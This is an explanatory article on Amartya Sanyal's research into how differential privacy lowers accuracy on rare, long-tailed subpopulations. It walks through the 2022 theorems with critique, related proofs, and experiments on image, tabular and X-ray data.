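# Amartya Sanyal on the costs of differential privacy for fairness and accuracy

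## The claim and the ideas behind it

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computer program reveals very little about any single person in its data. Large companies and governments use it. Amartya Sanyal, a machine learning researcher at the University of Copenhagen, has studied how much accuracy is lost by providing this guarantee, and for whom. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) argues that for some data, no learning algorithm can be strictly private, accurate overall and accurate on rare subgroups all at once. These data are long-tailed, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare.

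A program that ignores its training data and answers every yes-or-no question by coin flip is perfectly private and treats all subgroups alike, but it is wrong half the time. A program that doesn't have to be private can memorise the right answer for each rare example it meets. The 2022 paper argues that if the data has a long enough tail of rare examples, every accurate private algorithm will learn the common kinds well and do badly on the rare ones.

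Sanyal wrote the paper at ETH Zürich with Fanny Yang, of the computer science department, and Yaxi Hu, then in the mathematics department. Sanyal is now an assistant professor of computer science at Copenhagen, according to the Pioneer Centre for AI's page *Amartya Sanyal*, and leads a research group there called FoRML (Foundations of Responsible Machine Learning). Hu is a doctoral student at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, whose supervisors include Sanyal and Yang.

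### Differential privacy

Take two training sets that are identical except for one record: where one has Alice's data, the other has Bob's. Such a pair are neighbours. A private learning algorithm uses randomness, so that it could produce any of a range of models from the same data, and DP requires the probabilities of those models to be nearly the same for both sets. Formally, an algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set Z of possible outputs,

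P[A(S) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ Z] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome, to a factor of e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10, so a small ε guarantees strict privacy and a large one guarantees little. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit; one in a million is a typical choice. DP is called pure when δ is zero and approximate otherwise. The 2022 paper deals with approximate DP. Since every purely private algorithm also meets this looser definition, an impossibility result for approximate DP covers both.

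The inequality suggests why rare examples are a problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film is safe for children, and the training set contains exactly one puppet film, labelled "safe". Changing that label to "unsafe" produces a neighbouring dataset. A learner that always gets puppet films right would have to answer "safe" after training on the first set and "unsafe" after training on the second, but DP forbids that kind of dependence on one record. If the learner is right with the same probability q in both cases and δ is zero, the inequality gives q ≤ e^ε(1 − q), so q can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, barely better than guessing, and 73% at ε = 1. Thrillers do not have this problem if the training set contains thousands of them, because changing one label leaves nearly all the evidence in place.

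### DP-SGD

The definition sets a standard and leaves the method open. For neural networks the usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training works in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples and works out the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters that would reduce the error on those examples, and then it moves the parameters a little that way. DP-SGD changes the step as follows:

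1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example in it.
2. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a fixed bound, shrink it to the bound, and otherwise leave it alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise whose size is in proportion to the bound.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters.

Clipping limits how much any one example can contribute, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether that example was used. A little privacy is lost at each step, and an accounting procedure adds up these losses over all of training to give the final ε and δ.

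### Accuracy discrepancy

To measure unfairness, Sanyal and colleagues pool all the rare subpopulations into one minority group and compare its error with the error on the data as a whole. They call the difference the accuracy discrepancy and write it Γ:

Γ = error on the minority group − overall error.

In their slides for *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang illustrate this with the children's film problem, in which two genres are common and five are rare. One of the rare genres is the Ostern, the Eastern Bloc's version of the Western.

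| Genre | Share of the data | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 40% | 5% |
| Superhero | 40% | 5% |
| Black-and-white | 4% | 65% |
| Mimes | 4% | 75% |
| Silent | 4% | 80% |
| Puppet | 4% | 80% |
| Ostern | 4% | 50% |

The common genres contribute 4 points to the overall error (80% of the data at 5% error) and the rare ones contribute 14, for a total of 18%. The five rare genres are equally frequent, so the minority error is the average of their error rates, 70%. The discrepancy is therefore 70 − 18 = 52 points. Someone who looked only at the overall error would see a model that is right 82% of the time and might well deploy it, even though it is less accurate on puppet films than a coin flip.

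Γ is the error on rare genres minus the overall error, not minus the error on common genres. The gap between rare and common genres is 65 points, but the overall error includes the rare genres, so Γ is that gap times the common genres' share of the data, 0.8 × 65 = 52 points.

A large discrepancy may have causes other than privacy. A model with no privacy guarantee would also do worse on mime films than on thrillers if it had seen hardly any mime films. Measuring the effect of privacy requires training the same kind of model with and without DP and seeing how much larger the discrepancy is with it. A discrepancy of zero doesn't by itself make a model good, since the coin-flipping program also achieves it.

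### The long tail

Seven genres make only a short tail, so for a more realistic one Sanyal and colleagues use CelebA, a standard collection of face photographs, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as eyeglasses, bangs or a pointy nose. They treat each combination of attributes as a subpopulation. That makes 2^40 possible subpopulations, about 1.1 trillion, for a training set of 160,000 photographs, so nearly all of them are empty. Of those that occur, a few contain many photographs, but many contain only one. The paper cites other researchers who found the same pattern in collections of scenes, animals, trees and product listings.

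A minority subpopulation in this sense is any group with a rare combination of traits, including groups that nobody discriminates against, such as people with eyeglasses, bangs and a pointy nose. The paper leaves open how much the subpopulations that private training hurts overlap with the ones that matter in a given application.

For the proofs they use a simple model of this shape, adapted from Feldman's work on why learning algorithms memorise. A share p of the data belongs to the minority group and is split equally among N subpopulations, so each has probability p/N. The rest belongs to a small, fixed number of majority subpopulations, each with probability 1/k. The film example fits this model with p = 0.2, N = 5 and 1/k = 0.4.

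In the model, the number of rare subpopulations, N, grows with the number of training examples, m, so that the ratio c = N/m approaches a fixed value. Each rare subpopulation then gets p/c examples on average, however large the dataset becomes. With p = 0.2 and c = 1, that is a fifth of an example, and most rare subpopulations never appear in training. A non-private algorithm has nothing to memorise for those either. High minority error can therefore come from missing data or from the limit that DP puts on learning from a record seen once or twice.

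### Earlier work

Experiments showed the pattern before the 2022 proofs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained neural networks with and without DP-SGD and compared how much accuracy each group lost. In one experiment they mixed 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces with 500 of darker-skinned faces and had the network classify gender. In another they mixed 60,000 tweets in Standard American English with 1,000 in African-American English and had it classify sentiment. Both times DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the smaller group. Classes on which the ordinary network already did badly tended to lose the most accuracy. Group size did not fully explain the losses, since reptiles were fairly rare in a set of wildlife photographs and the private network still recognised them well.

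To find the cause, they switched to handwritten digits and cut the number of training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. The ordinary network classified 97% of the 8s correctly, compared with 99% of the 2s, whose number they had not reduced. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 98% on the 2s and 77% on the 8s. Clipping without noise left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, as did noise without clipping, so most of the damage came from the combination. A batch of 256 images contains only two or three 8s, and their gradients are large because the network has learned to classify them poorly. In the private run, the average gradient for the 8s still had a length of 110 after 60 passes through the data, while the clipping bound was 1. Clipping therefore removed more than 99% of the length, and noise was added to the little that remained.

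This is strong evidence, but only about DP-SGD. At ε = 6.23, the one-record arithmetic from the puppet film allows a learner to be right 99.8% of the time about something it has seen once, and the limit is even looser for something it has seen 500 times. That limit therefore cannot explain why accuracy on the 8s fell to 77%, and a better private algorithm might have avoided the drop. Settling whether every private algorithm must fail on some rare group takes a proof.

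Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) attempted such a proof in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*. They took fairness to mean equal rates of false positives or of false negatives across groups, and argued that DP sometimes rules out exact equality even for a learner that knows the whole data distribution. They claimed that under pure DP, an algorithm that always outputs a fair classifier can be no more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal later found a gap in the argument. The proof relies on a certain classifier being unfair, but that classifier is fair. Agarwal also proved a stronger theorem, which holds even if the error rates need only be roughly equal.

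Agarwal's short proof depends on privacy being pure, meaning δ = 0. In that case, a model that has any chance of coming out of training on one dataset must have some chance on every neighbouring dataset, because e^ε times zero is still zero. Any dataset can be reached through a series of neighbours, so the same model has some chance of coming out on every dataset. An algorithm guaranteed never to output an unfair model can therefore output only models that are fair on all possible data, and only constant models are. If δ is even slightly above zero, a model with a tiny chance on one dataset may have none on the next, so the argument no longer extends to every dataset. The proof also fails if the algorithm may output an unfair model even once in a billion runs.

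Sanyal and colleagues object that the earlier theorems assume pure DP, which practitioners rarely use, and that the proofs fail if either pure DP or perfect reliability about fairness is relaxed. They also object that the theorems do not show how unfairness changes as privacy gets stricter or as the data change, and that the theorems come without experiments. Their own theorems use approximate DP and give a lower bound on the discrepancy. This bound rises as ε shrinks and as c grows.

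In the 2019 paper, Cummings and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability. This is compatible with the 2022 claim because the two results rest on different assumptions about data. The hopeful result uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, in which a learner can be given as many examples as it needs to reach a given accuracy. In the long-tailed model, extra examples bring extra rare subpopulations, so some subpopulations always have too few examples to learn from.

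Sanyal regards the conflict as one instance of a wider problem with data. According to the abstract of a talk Sanyal gave in Copenhagen in 2023 (DeLTA Lab, *DeLTA seminar by Amartya Sanyal*), researchers have made real progress on trustworthy algorithms but have often ignored the role of inadequate data. Real-world data are "often noisy, limited, and long-tailed", according to the same abstract. In the talk, Sanyal presented the work on privacy and fairness alongside work on how noisy data make a model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

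The same difficulty arises where nobody is training a model. *Building trustworthy ML*, a later tutorial by Sanyal and Țifrea, describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published its page-view statistics under DP. Worldwide, fewer than 1% of the published figures were spurious, but in a naive first version, more than 99% of the figures for seven Pacific island nations with little traffic were spurious. Exempting small communities from privacy protection would be a poor remedy because they are also the easiest to expose. The tutorial reports that attacks on the 2010 US census could fully reconstruct 80% of the responses from Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders in North Carolina.

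## What the proofs establish

The 2022 proofs use only the definition of DP, so they apply to every private learning algorithm, including those not yet invented. They use a lemma about how well a private learner can do on a kind of example it has seen only a few times. The lemma is correct, and applied directly it shows that privacy can greatly reduce accuracy on rare subpopulations. The theorems that Sanyal and colleagues derive from it are weaker evidence of this harm, because a learner with no privacy can be just as unfair under the same conditions.

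### The learning problem

In the long-tailed model, each of the N rare subpopulations appears p/c times in the training set on average. For large m, the count follows a Poisson distribution, so a fraction e^(−p/c) of the rare subpopulations never appear. This fraction is 37% when the average is one appearance and 5% when it is three. Each common subpopulation appears about m/k times, which grows with the dataset.

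All members of a subpopulation have the same label. The proofs draw the true labels at random from a distribution called the label prior, which represents what the learner doesn't know in advance. The symbol ‖F‖∞ stands for the highest probability that this prior gives to any label of any subpopulation, which is 0.5 for two equally likely labels and 0.1 for ten. Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 also assume that the labels of different subpopulations are independent. A learner can then only guess the label of a subpopulation it has never seen, and it guesses wrong with probability at least 1 − ‖F‖∞. The independence assumption is harsh because it rules out learning about one subpopulation from another, whereas a real network might get puppet films right because it has seen cartoons.

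### Lemma 1

The proof extends the argument about a single puppet film to puppet films that appear s times in the training set.

1. Take two labellings that agree on everything except puppet films, which are "safe" in one and "unsafe" in the other. The two training sets differ in s records.
2. Change those records one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so s changes multiply it by at most e^(sε), plus a small term of roughly sδ.
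3. Suppose the learner is right about puppet films with probability at least q under both labellings. It then answers "safe" with probability at least q on the first set and at most 1 − q on the second. Leaving out the δ term, q ≤ e^(sε)(1 − q).
4. If sε is at most log 2, then e^(sε) is at most 2 and q is at most 2/3. Under at least one of the two labellings, the learner errs at least a third of the time.
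5. The same holds for any pair of labels, so there is at most one label on which the learner errs less than a third of the time. The prior gives that label a probability of at most ‖F‖∞.

A private learner's probability of error is therefore at least about (1 − ‖F‖∞)/3 on any subpopulation that appears at most s₀ times, where s₀ is the smaller of log 2/ε and log(1/2δ), rounded down. The log(1/2δ) limit keeps the δ term small. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-5, s₀ is 6. At ε = 1, s₀ is 0, so the lemma covers only subpopulations that never appear.

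For two equally likely labels, averaging step 3 over both labellings gives a tighter lower bound on the error of 1/(1 + e^(sε)), again leaving out δ. With six appearances and ε = 0.1, the bound is 35%, about twice the lemma's 17%. This bound also applies when s exceeds s₀.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had already proved a bound of this kind for subpopulations seen once and noted that the argument extends to those seen several times.

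### Theorems 1 and 2 without the privacy

Theorem 1 covers learners with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on subpopulations seen more than once. For any α below 0.025, some label prior and values of p and c give such a learner an overall error of at most α and an accuracy discrepancy Γ of at least 0.5. The proof sets c = 10 and p to at most 0.26. Each rare subpopulation then appears at most 0.026 times on average, and about 97% of rare subpopulations never appear. The prior gives no label a probability above 10%.

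The discrepancy of a learner without privacy that memorises every label it sees can be calculated from the paper's definitions. This learner is wrong about unseen subpopulations at least 90% of the time, so its minority error is at least 0.9 × 0.974, or 88%. At p = 0.26 its discrepancy is at least 0.74 × 0.88 = 0.65, so missing data alone produces a larger gap than the one in the theorem.

There are at least ten labels here, so random guessing is right at most 10% of the time, while a learner with a discrepancy of 0.5 could be right almost half the time on the minority. Sanyal and colleagues comment that a discrepancy of 0.5 means the algorithm does worse than random chance on the minority, which would be right for two labels. The proof also mistakenly puts the error on unseen subpopulations at no more than 10%, when the prior implies at least 90%. The theorem still holds, because a smaller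 p brings the overall error back down.

Theorem 2 is more general. It assumes independent labels, p below 1/2, p/c of at most 1, and a learner that errs with probability at most p₁ on any subpopulation seen more than s₀ times. The overall error is then at most p + p₁, and

Γ ≥ (1 − ‖F‖∞)(1 − p)γ₀ / 3,

where γ₀ estimates the share of rare subpopulations that appear at most s₀ times. Stricter privacy raises s₀, and a larger c makes appearances rarer, so both push γ₀ towards 1. This is the sense in which the theorem ties unfairness to ε and c.

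But the condition p/c ≤ 1 means that at least 37% of rare subpopulations never appear. Even a non-private learner that gets everything else right has a discrepancy of at least 0.37(1 − ‖F‖∞)(1 − p). That exceeds the theorem's bound, which has a factor of at most a third in place of 0.37.

The second difficulty is in the accuracy assumptions. Theorem 1 requires a learner that gives a subpopulation seen twice one label with certainty, and a different label with certainty after two records change. If labels are independent, no learner with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 can do that. The detailed version of Theorem 2 in the paper's appendix subtracts (1 − p)p₁ from the bound, a term the main text omits. With two equally likely labels and ε = 0.1, DP forces an error of about 33% on a subpopulation seen seven times, so p₁ can't be much below 0.33, and the corrected bound is negative.

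The proofs need accuracy only on the common subpopulations, which appear so often in a large dataset that a private learner can get them right. Limiting the accuracy assumption to these subpopulations repairs both theorems, but it doesn't answer the objection about missing data.

### What privacy adds

Lemma 1 doesn't need the condition p/c ≤ 1, and without it the lemma shows how much privacy can raise minority error. In an example with ε = 0.1, δ = 10^-5, two equally likely labels and an average of three appearances per rare subpopulation, about 97% of rare subpopulations appear six times or fewer. By the lemma, a private learner's minority error is then at least 0.97/6, or 16%, and the sharper limit raises this minimum to 42%. A lookup table without privacy, which stores the label of every subpopulation it has seen and guesses the rest, errs on half of the 5% that never appear, which is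 2.5%.

The following figures, calculated in the same way from the paper's definitions, separate the two causes of error.

| Average appearances (p/c) | Rare subpopulations never seen | Minority error of a lookup table without privacy | Minority error of any learner with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 41% | at least 49% |
| 1 | 37% | 18% | at least 47% |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5% | at least 42% |
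| 10 | 0.005% | 0.002% | at least 27% |

When rare subpopulations hardly ever appear, nearly all of the error comes from missing data, and privacy makes little difference. Privacy does the most damage to subpopulations with a handful of examples each, which is enough for an ordinary learner but too few for a private one. Theorem 2's condition excludes most of these cases.

The paper's worked example falls in the range where data are scarce. It uses randomised response, an old survey technique for protecting people who answer sensitive questions. The learner flips each yes-or-no label in the training set with probability η, takes a majority vote within each subpopulation, and guesses at random for any subpopulation missing from the training set. This satisfies pure DP with ε = log((1 − η)/η), which is 0.1 for η = 0.475. Sanyal and colleagues set m = N = 100,000, k = 10 and p = 0.2. This gives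 eight common subpopulations with about 10,000 examples each, and the majority vote is almost always correct for these. Each rare subpopulation appears 0.2 times on average.

The paper puts the error on subpopulations seen fewer than five times at 35% or more, and an exact calculation gives over 46%. The discrepancy is about 0.40. If the learner doesn't flip any labels, and so has no privacy, the discrepancy is still 0.33. Missing data therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the unfairness in the example.

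With fifteen times as many examples and the same 100,000 rare subpopulations, the average rises to three appearances per subpopulation. The discrepancy then becomes about 0.37 with the flipping and 0.02 without it. This example illustrates the paper's thesis much better than the paper's own.

### Theorem 3

Theorem 3 concerns the opposite trade, in which a learner gives up accuracy and becomes fair. It requires extremely strict privacy, with ε shrinking in proportion to 1/m. For the dataset in the worked example, ε would be about 0.00008. At that level, s₀ is close to the number of times that even a common subpopulation appears, so the learner does badly on those as well. The theorem gives a lower bound on the overall error and an upper bound on the discrepancy:

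error ≥ (1 − ‖F‖∞)(p + r(1 − p)) / 3,

Γ ≤ (1 − p)(1 − r(1 − ‖F‖∞)/3),

where r is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as privacy gets stricter.

The upper bound on Γ falls as r rises, but never below two thirds of (1 − p). With p = 0.2 that is 0.53, and with two equally likely labels its minimum is 0.67. A learner that is perfect on common subpopulations and flips a coin for every rare one has a discrepancy of only 0.4, so the theorem doesn't rule out severe unfairness.

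Its conclusion still holds in the limit, for a simpler reason. As ε and δ approach zero, the learner's output stops depending on the data. If the two labels are equally likely, the learner is then wrong half the time on every input, so the discrepancy is zero.

### Measuring against the best possible learner

Feldman's paper separates the causes more cleanly by measuring excess error, which is the error beyond that of the best possible learner with the same data. Missing data also raises the best learner's error, so excess error does not include that effect.

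One of Feldman's examples has two subgroups, each containing 5,000 subpopulations and ten equally likely labels. Frequencies follow Zipf's law: the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The larger subgroup supplies 50,000 training examples and the smaller one 10,000. Feldman then limits memorisation so that adding an example to the training set can raise the chance of predicting its label by at most one half. With ten labels, this limit reduces accuracy as much as DP for the labels alone at ε = ln 6, about 1.8.

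The best possible error is 1.8% in the larger subgroup and 11.3% in the smaller one. The limit that privacy places on memorisation adds at least about 1.5 points to the first and 3.5 to the second. Taken at face value, these increases widen the gap between the subgroups from 9.5 points to 11.5, so most of the gap exists without privacy.

The number of subpopulations in a subgroup matters as well as its size. In another of Feldman's cases, both subgroups supply 50,000 examples, but one has 25,000 subpopulations instead of 5,000. That subgroup's best possible error is 10.7%, and the limit adds about 3.1 points, again roughly twice what it adds for the easier subgroup.

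### A bound in the other direction

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*. They prove that the difference in fairness between a private model and its non-private counterpart shrinks in proportion to √d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. One of their fairness measures, like Γ, compares a group's accuracy with overall accuracy.

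The proof has two parts. The first shows that if a model classifies most of a group with a wide margin, a small change in its parameters flips few predictions, so the group's accuracy barely changes. The margin is the amount by which the model's score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for any other label. The second part shows that differential privacy changes the parameters only slightly. This requires a strongly convex training objective, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Regularised logistic regression has such an objective, but neural networks generally do not.

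The guarantees can be tight. For logistic regression with ε = 1 and groups defined by sex, Mangold and colleagues calculate that, with 99% probability, privacy changes the gap between group and overall accuracy by at most 0.0975 on CelebA, with 182,339 training examples, and by at most 0.0026 on a census dataset with about 1.5 million. They say incompatibility results like the 2022 paper's usually concern "unrealistic cases that are hardly encountered in practice".

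The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of group. Men and women in CelebA are two large groups, and each gains examples as the dataset grows. In the long-tailed model, new examples bring new subpopulations. Suppose a logistic regression has a separate parameter for each subpopulation. If a subpopulation never appears in the data, its parameter stays at zero, so its margin is zero too. This violates the proof's assumption that the average of one over the margin is finite. If the subpopulation appears s times, regularisation keeps its margin proportional to s/n. The bound is then of order √N/(sε), which grows with the dataset instead of shrinking. Mangold and colleagues' theorem is reassuring about large groups with confident predictions, but it gives no guarantee for a subpopulation with three examples.

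Their bound is also relative. If the non-private model treats a group badly, a private model that stays close to it does too.

Later proofs deal with neural networks directly, but they cover only DP-SGD. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, note that the 2022 analysis lets the number of training samples go to infinity, and they derive bounds for finite datasets. Their upper bound on a group's loss has one term for limited data, which shrinks as 1/√n, and another for the privacy noise. Both terms are inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. The noise term is also larger for groups whose distinguishing features are faint.

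*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer network trained with DP-SGD has a higher test error on atypical examples than on the data as a whole. In the analysis, clipping shrinks the updates that would let the network memorise these examples, and noise disrupts what remains of those updates.

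In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that privacy noise can widen or narrow the gap between two groups whose data follow bell curves, depending on the curves. They train a separate classifier for each group and add noise to the inputs. They measure how easy each group is to classify by the squared distance between its two classes divided by eight times the variance.

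In one of Nichani and colleagues' examples where the gap shrinks, the scores start at about 11.5 and 0.42. By a calculation from their formula, adding noise with a variance of 1 brings them to 0.68 and 0.38. The gap nearly disappears because the better-off group's score falls sharply, while the worse-off group's falls slightly. This is consistent with Lemma 1, because they analyse the best classifier for a known distribution, and a learner who knows the distribution has no rare examples to memorise.

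## What the experiments found

The proofs assume independent labels, which real data rarely have, so they don't show how much privacy reduces fairness and accuracy in practice. Sanyal and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data, two image collections and a table of data about law students. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model without privacy on each dataset.

### The 2022 experiments

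For the artificial data, Sanyal and his coauthors placed clusters of points at random corners of high-dimensional cubes and, as in the proofs, gave each cluster an independent random yes-or-no label. A few clusters were common and many were rare, and the rare ones together made up 20% of the data (p = 0.2). They trained classifiers with DP-SGD at values of ε from 0.1 to 10 and varied c, the ratio of rare clusters to training examples.

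As c rose, accuracy on the rare clusters fell while overall accuracy hardly changed. With p = 0.2, a ten-point drop on the minority lowers overall accuracy by only two points. A larger c leaves fewer examples per cluster, which reduces any learner's accuracy, but the gap grew most under strict privacy. The trend was the same with p = 0.5.

Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, to classify gender on CelebA. Eleven of the other attributes divide the photographs into 2^11 = 2,048 possible subpopulations. Those with fewer than 40 photographs in the test set of 20,000 formed the minority group. The researchers also tried cut-offs from 5 to 100 and found the largest gaps at the lowest cut-offs.

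These subpopulations are more common than the ones in the proofs. The training set is eight times the size of the test set, so a subpopulation with 39 test photographs probably has about 300 training photographs. At ε = 0.1, Lemma 1 covers subpopulations with at most six training examples. If private training hurts a group with 300, the lemma doesn't apply, so the cause must be something about DP-SGD.

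CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, but it has no attributes for dividing them into groups. Sanyal and colleagues instead used published influence scores, which estimate how much including a training image raises the chance that a network classifies a given image correctly. They counted a training image as atypical if its influence on itself was above 0.1. The minority group consisted of the test images on which at least one atypical training image had an influence above 0.1. The researchers then trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

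This design is closer to the theory than the CelebA one because each minority image depends on a particular training example. It also builds part of the result into the definition of the minority images, since they are the ones an ordinary network gets right with help from a single training image, and DP is designed to limit that kind of help.

The Law School experiment used a dataset of 21,000 records with 12 features each. The model was a private random forest, in which ten decision trees vote on the answer. Two yes-or-no attributes define the minority, so it is an ordinary demographic group rather than a long tail of small ones. The experiment is still useful because random forests have no gradients to clip, while the other three experiments all rely on DP-SGD.

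### Two phases

On the artificial data, CIFAR-10 and Law School, the gap first widens and then narrows as ε grows and privacy loosens. At the smallest ε, the classifier for the artificial data is right only about 60% of the time, so its accuracy on the minority can't be much lower. With looser privacy, the model learns the common clusters and the gap widens. Once overall accuracy reaches about 80% (75% on CIFAR-10), loosening privacy further mostly improves accuracy on the rare examples, and the gap narrows. Among accurate models, stricter privacy therefore means a larger gap, as Theorem 2 suggests. The small gap at low ε matches the idea behind Theorem 3, that a private learner can be fair by being inaccurate.

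On CelebA, the experiments showed only the later phase, in which the gap shrinks steadily as ε grows. The network was already accurate at the strictest privacy level tested, so the experiments never reached the range in which it fails on everyone.

Sanyal and colleagues present nearly all of their experimental results as plots. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) summarize earlier work in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* and put the accuracy gaps at about 7% on CelebA and 10% on CIFAR-10.

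The later phase on CIFAR-10 probably begins at a fairly loose ε. Berrada and colleagues trained private networks on CIFAR-10 from scratch and reached 50–55% accuracy at ε = 1 and 77–81% at ε = 8. An ε this loose allows far better results on rare images than DP-SGD achieves, as was true for the rare 8s in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment.

### Two sets of attributes

Sanyal and colleagues end with a result that complicates their account. In the main experiment, they divided CelebA photographs by eleven attributes, which they call Set A: pointy nose, earrings, wavy hair, lipstick, heavy makeup, "attractive", receding hairline, blurry, bangs, hat and eyeglasses. They then divided the same photographs by eleven others, Set B: arched eyebrows, bags under the eyes, blond hair, double chin, high cheekbones, pale skin, rosy cheeks, straight hair, necklace, necktie and young.

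Both sets produce subpopulations of very similar sizes. Compared with ordinary training, private training greatly widened the gap for the small subpopulations of Set A but not for those of Set B, so size alone doesn't determine which subpopulations lose accuracy.

They leave the reason open. Set A may pick out harder photographs, since hats, eyeglasses, bangs and blur all hide part of a face and nothing in Set B does. Eyeglasses make this task harder even without privacy. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues report that an ordinary network classified gender correctly in 95.8% of CelebA photographs without eyeglasses and 89.7% of those with them. A network can classify a young man with a double chin and a necktie from what it has learned about other men, because he looks much like them, even if his subpopulation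 is tiny.

### What noise and clipping do

If size doesn't settle the matter, the next place to look is the training method. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, measure harm by a group's extra loss, where loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise. They approximate what one step of DP-SGD does to each group and split the extra loss into a part from clipping and a part from noise. For a group a, the noise part is

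(η²/2) · Tr(H_a) · C²σ².

Here η is the size of the training step, C is the clipping bound, and σ is the strength of the noise relative to that bound. Tr(H_a), the trace of the Hessian matrix, measures how sharply the group's loss curves as the parameters change. Noise moves the parameters in random directions, and the resulting increases and decreases in loss cancel out on average only where the loss is linear. If a group's loss is at a sharp minimum, noise in any direction increases it.

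For a simple linear classifier, Tran and colleagues show that the curvature is large for examples with large input values and for those near the decision boundary, where a small change in the model flips the answer. The harm from clipping depends mainly on the size of a group's gradients. Raising the bound C shifts harm from clipping to noise, since a higher bound clips less but requires more noise.

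Tran and colleagues also prove that clipping must hurt one group more than another under a very demanding condition. A group that makes up a tenth of the data would need an average gradient more than 24 times as long as the other group's to meet it. On Adult, a set of US census records, Esipova and colleagues found that the bound behind this condition was negative throughout training, even though clipping did hurt one group more. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, which are more informative than the theorem, a group's share of the data seemed to matter less than its gradients. This fits the contrast between Set A and Set B.

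Esipova and colleagues argue that the length of the gradients matters mostly because clipping changes the direction of the update. Suppose a batch contains eight common examples, whose gradients each have length 1 and point north, and one rare example, whose gradient has length 8 and points east. Their sum points north-east. With a clipping bound of 1, the rare gradient shrinks to length 1, and the sum points about seven degrees east of north. Clipping also shortens the update. A larger step size can make up for the lost length but can't correct the direction, and the same error recurs in batch after batch.

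To compare errors in step length with errors in step direction, researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with few 8s and added no noise. The network that took steps of the wrong length in the right direction classified 99.0% of the 2s and 93.5% of the 8s correctly. The network that took steps in the wrong direction classified 96.8% of the 2s and 84.1% of the 8s correctly.

They then tried DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which shrinks all the gradients in a batch by the same factor. This keeps the direction of the update, except for the effect of clipping a few very long gradients. The table gives the accuracy for each group with the noise included, at ε = 5.90 for the digits and ε = 2.49 for CelebA.

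| Group | No privacy | DP-SGD | DPSGD-Global-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Digit 8 (rare) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| CelebA, no eyeglasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, eyeglasses (rare) | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

Training privately with DP-SGD lowers accuracy by 58 points on the 8s but only 9 on the 2s. The other private method gives practically the same privacy guarantee and is 39 points more accurate than DP-SGD on the 8s, so the guarantee can't explain that gap. Much of the harm in experiments like these comes from the algorithm, not from differential privacy.

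### Pre-trained networks

A good enough algorithm might remove the extra harm entirely, at least for groups of reasonable size. Berrada and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, report a case where this seems to happen. They trained a network without privacy on 14 million public photographs from ImageNet-21K. They then continued training it with DP-SGD on chest X-rays from two collections, CheXpert (224,000 X-rays) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000), using very large batches and carefully chosen noise levels.

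The X-ray experiments measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with a given condition higher than a random one without it.

| Collection | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |

For each demographic group, they subtracted the group's AUC from the overall AUC and averaged the result over 20 training runs. At ε = 8, the private models had about the same disparities as the non-private ones. On MIMIC-CXR, this also held for combinations of age, sex and race, although the differences between private and non-private models varied more in small groups.

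On MIMIC-CXR, the largest disparity between groups grew as privacy became stricter, from ε = 8 to ε = 0.5. The non-private model had larger maximum disparities than the private models by age and insurance, but smaller ones by race and sex.

Pre-training probably explains much of the good result. Lemma 1's lower bound shrinks as the label prior becomes more informative, and a pre-trained network already recognises edges, shapes and textures, so it has less to learn from the private X-rays. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the photographs used in pre-training, which is acceptable only if they are not sensitive.

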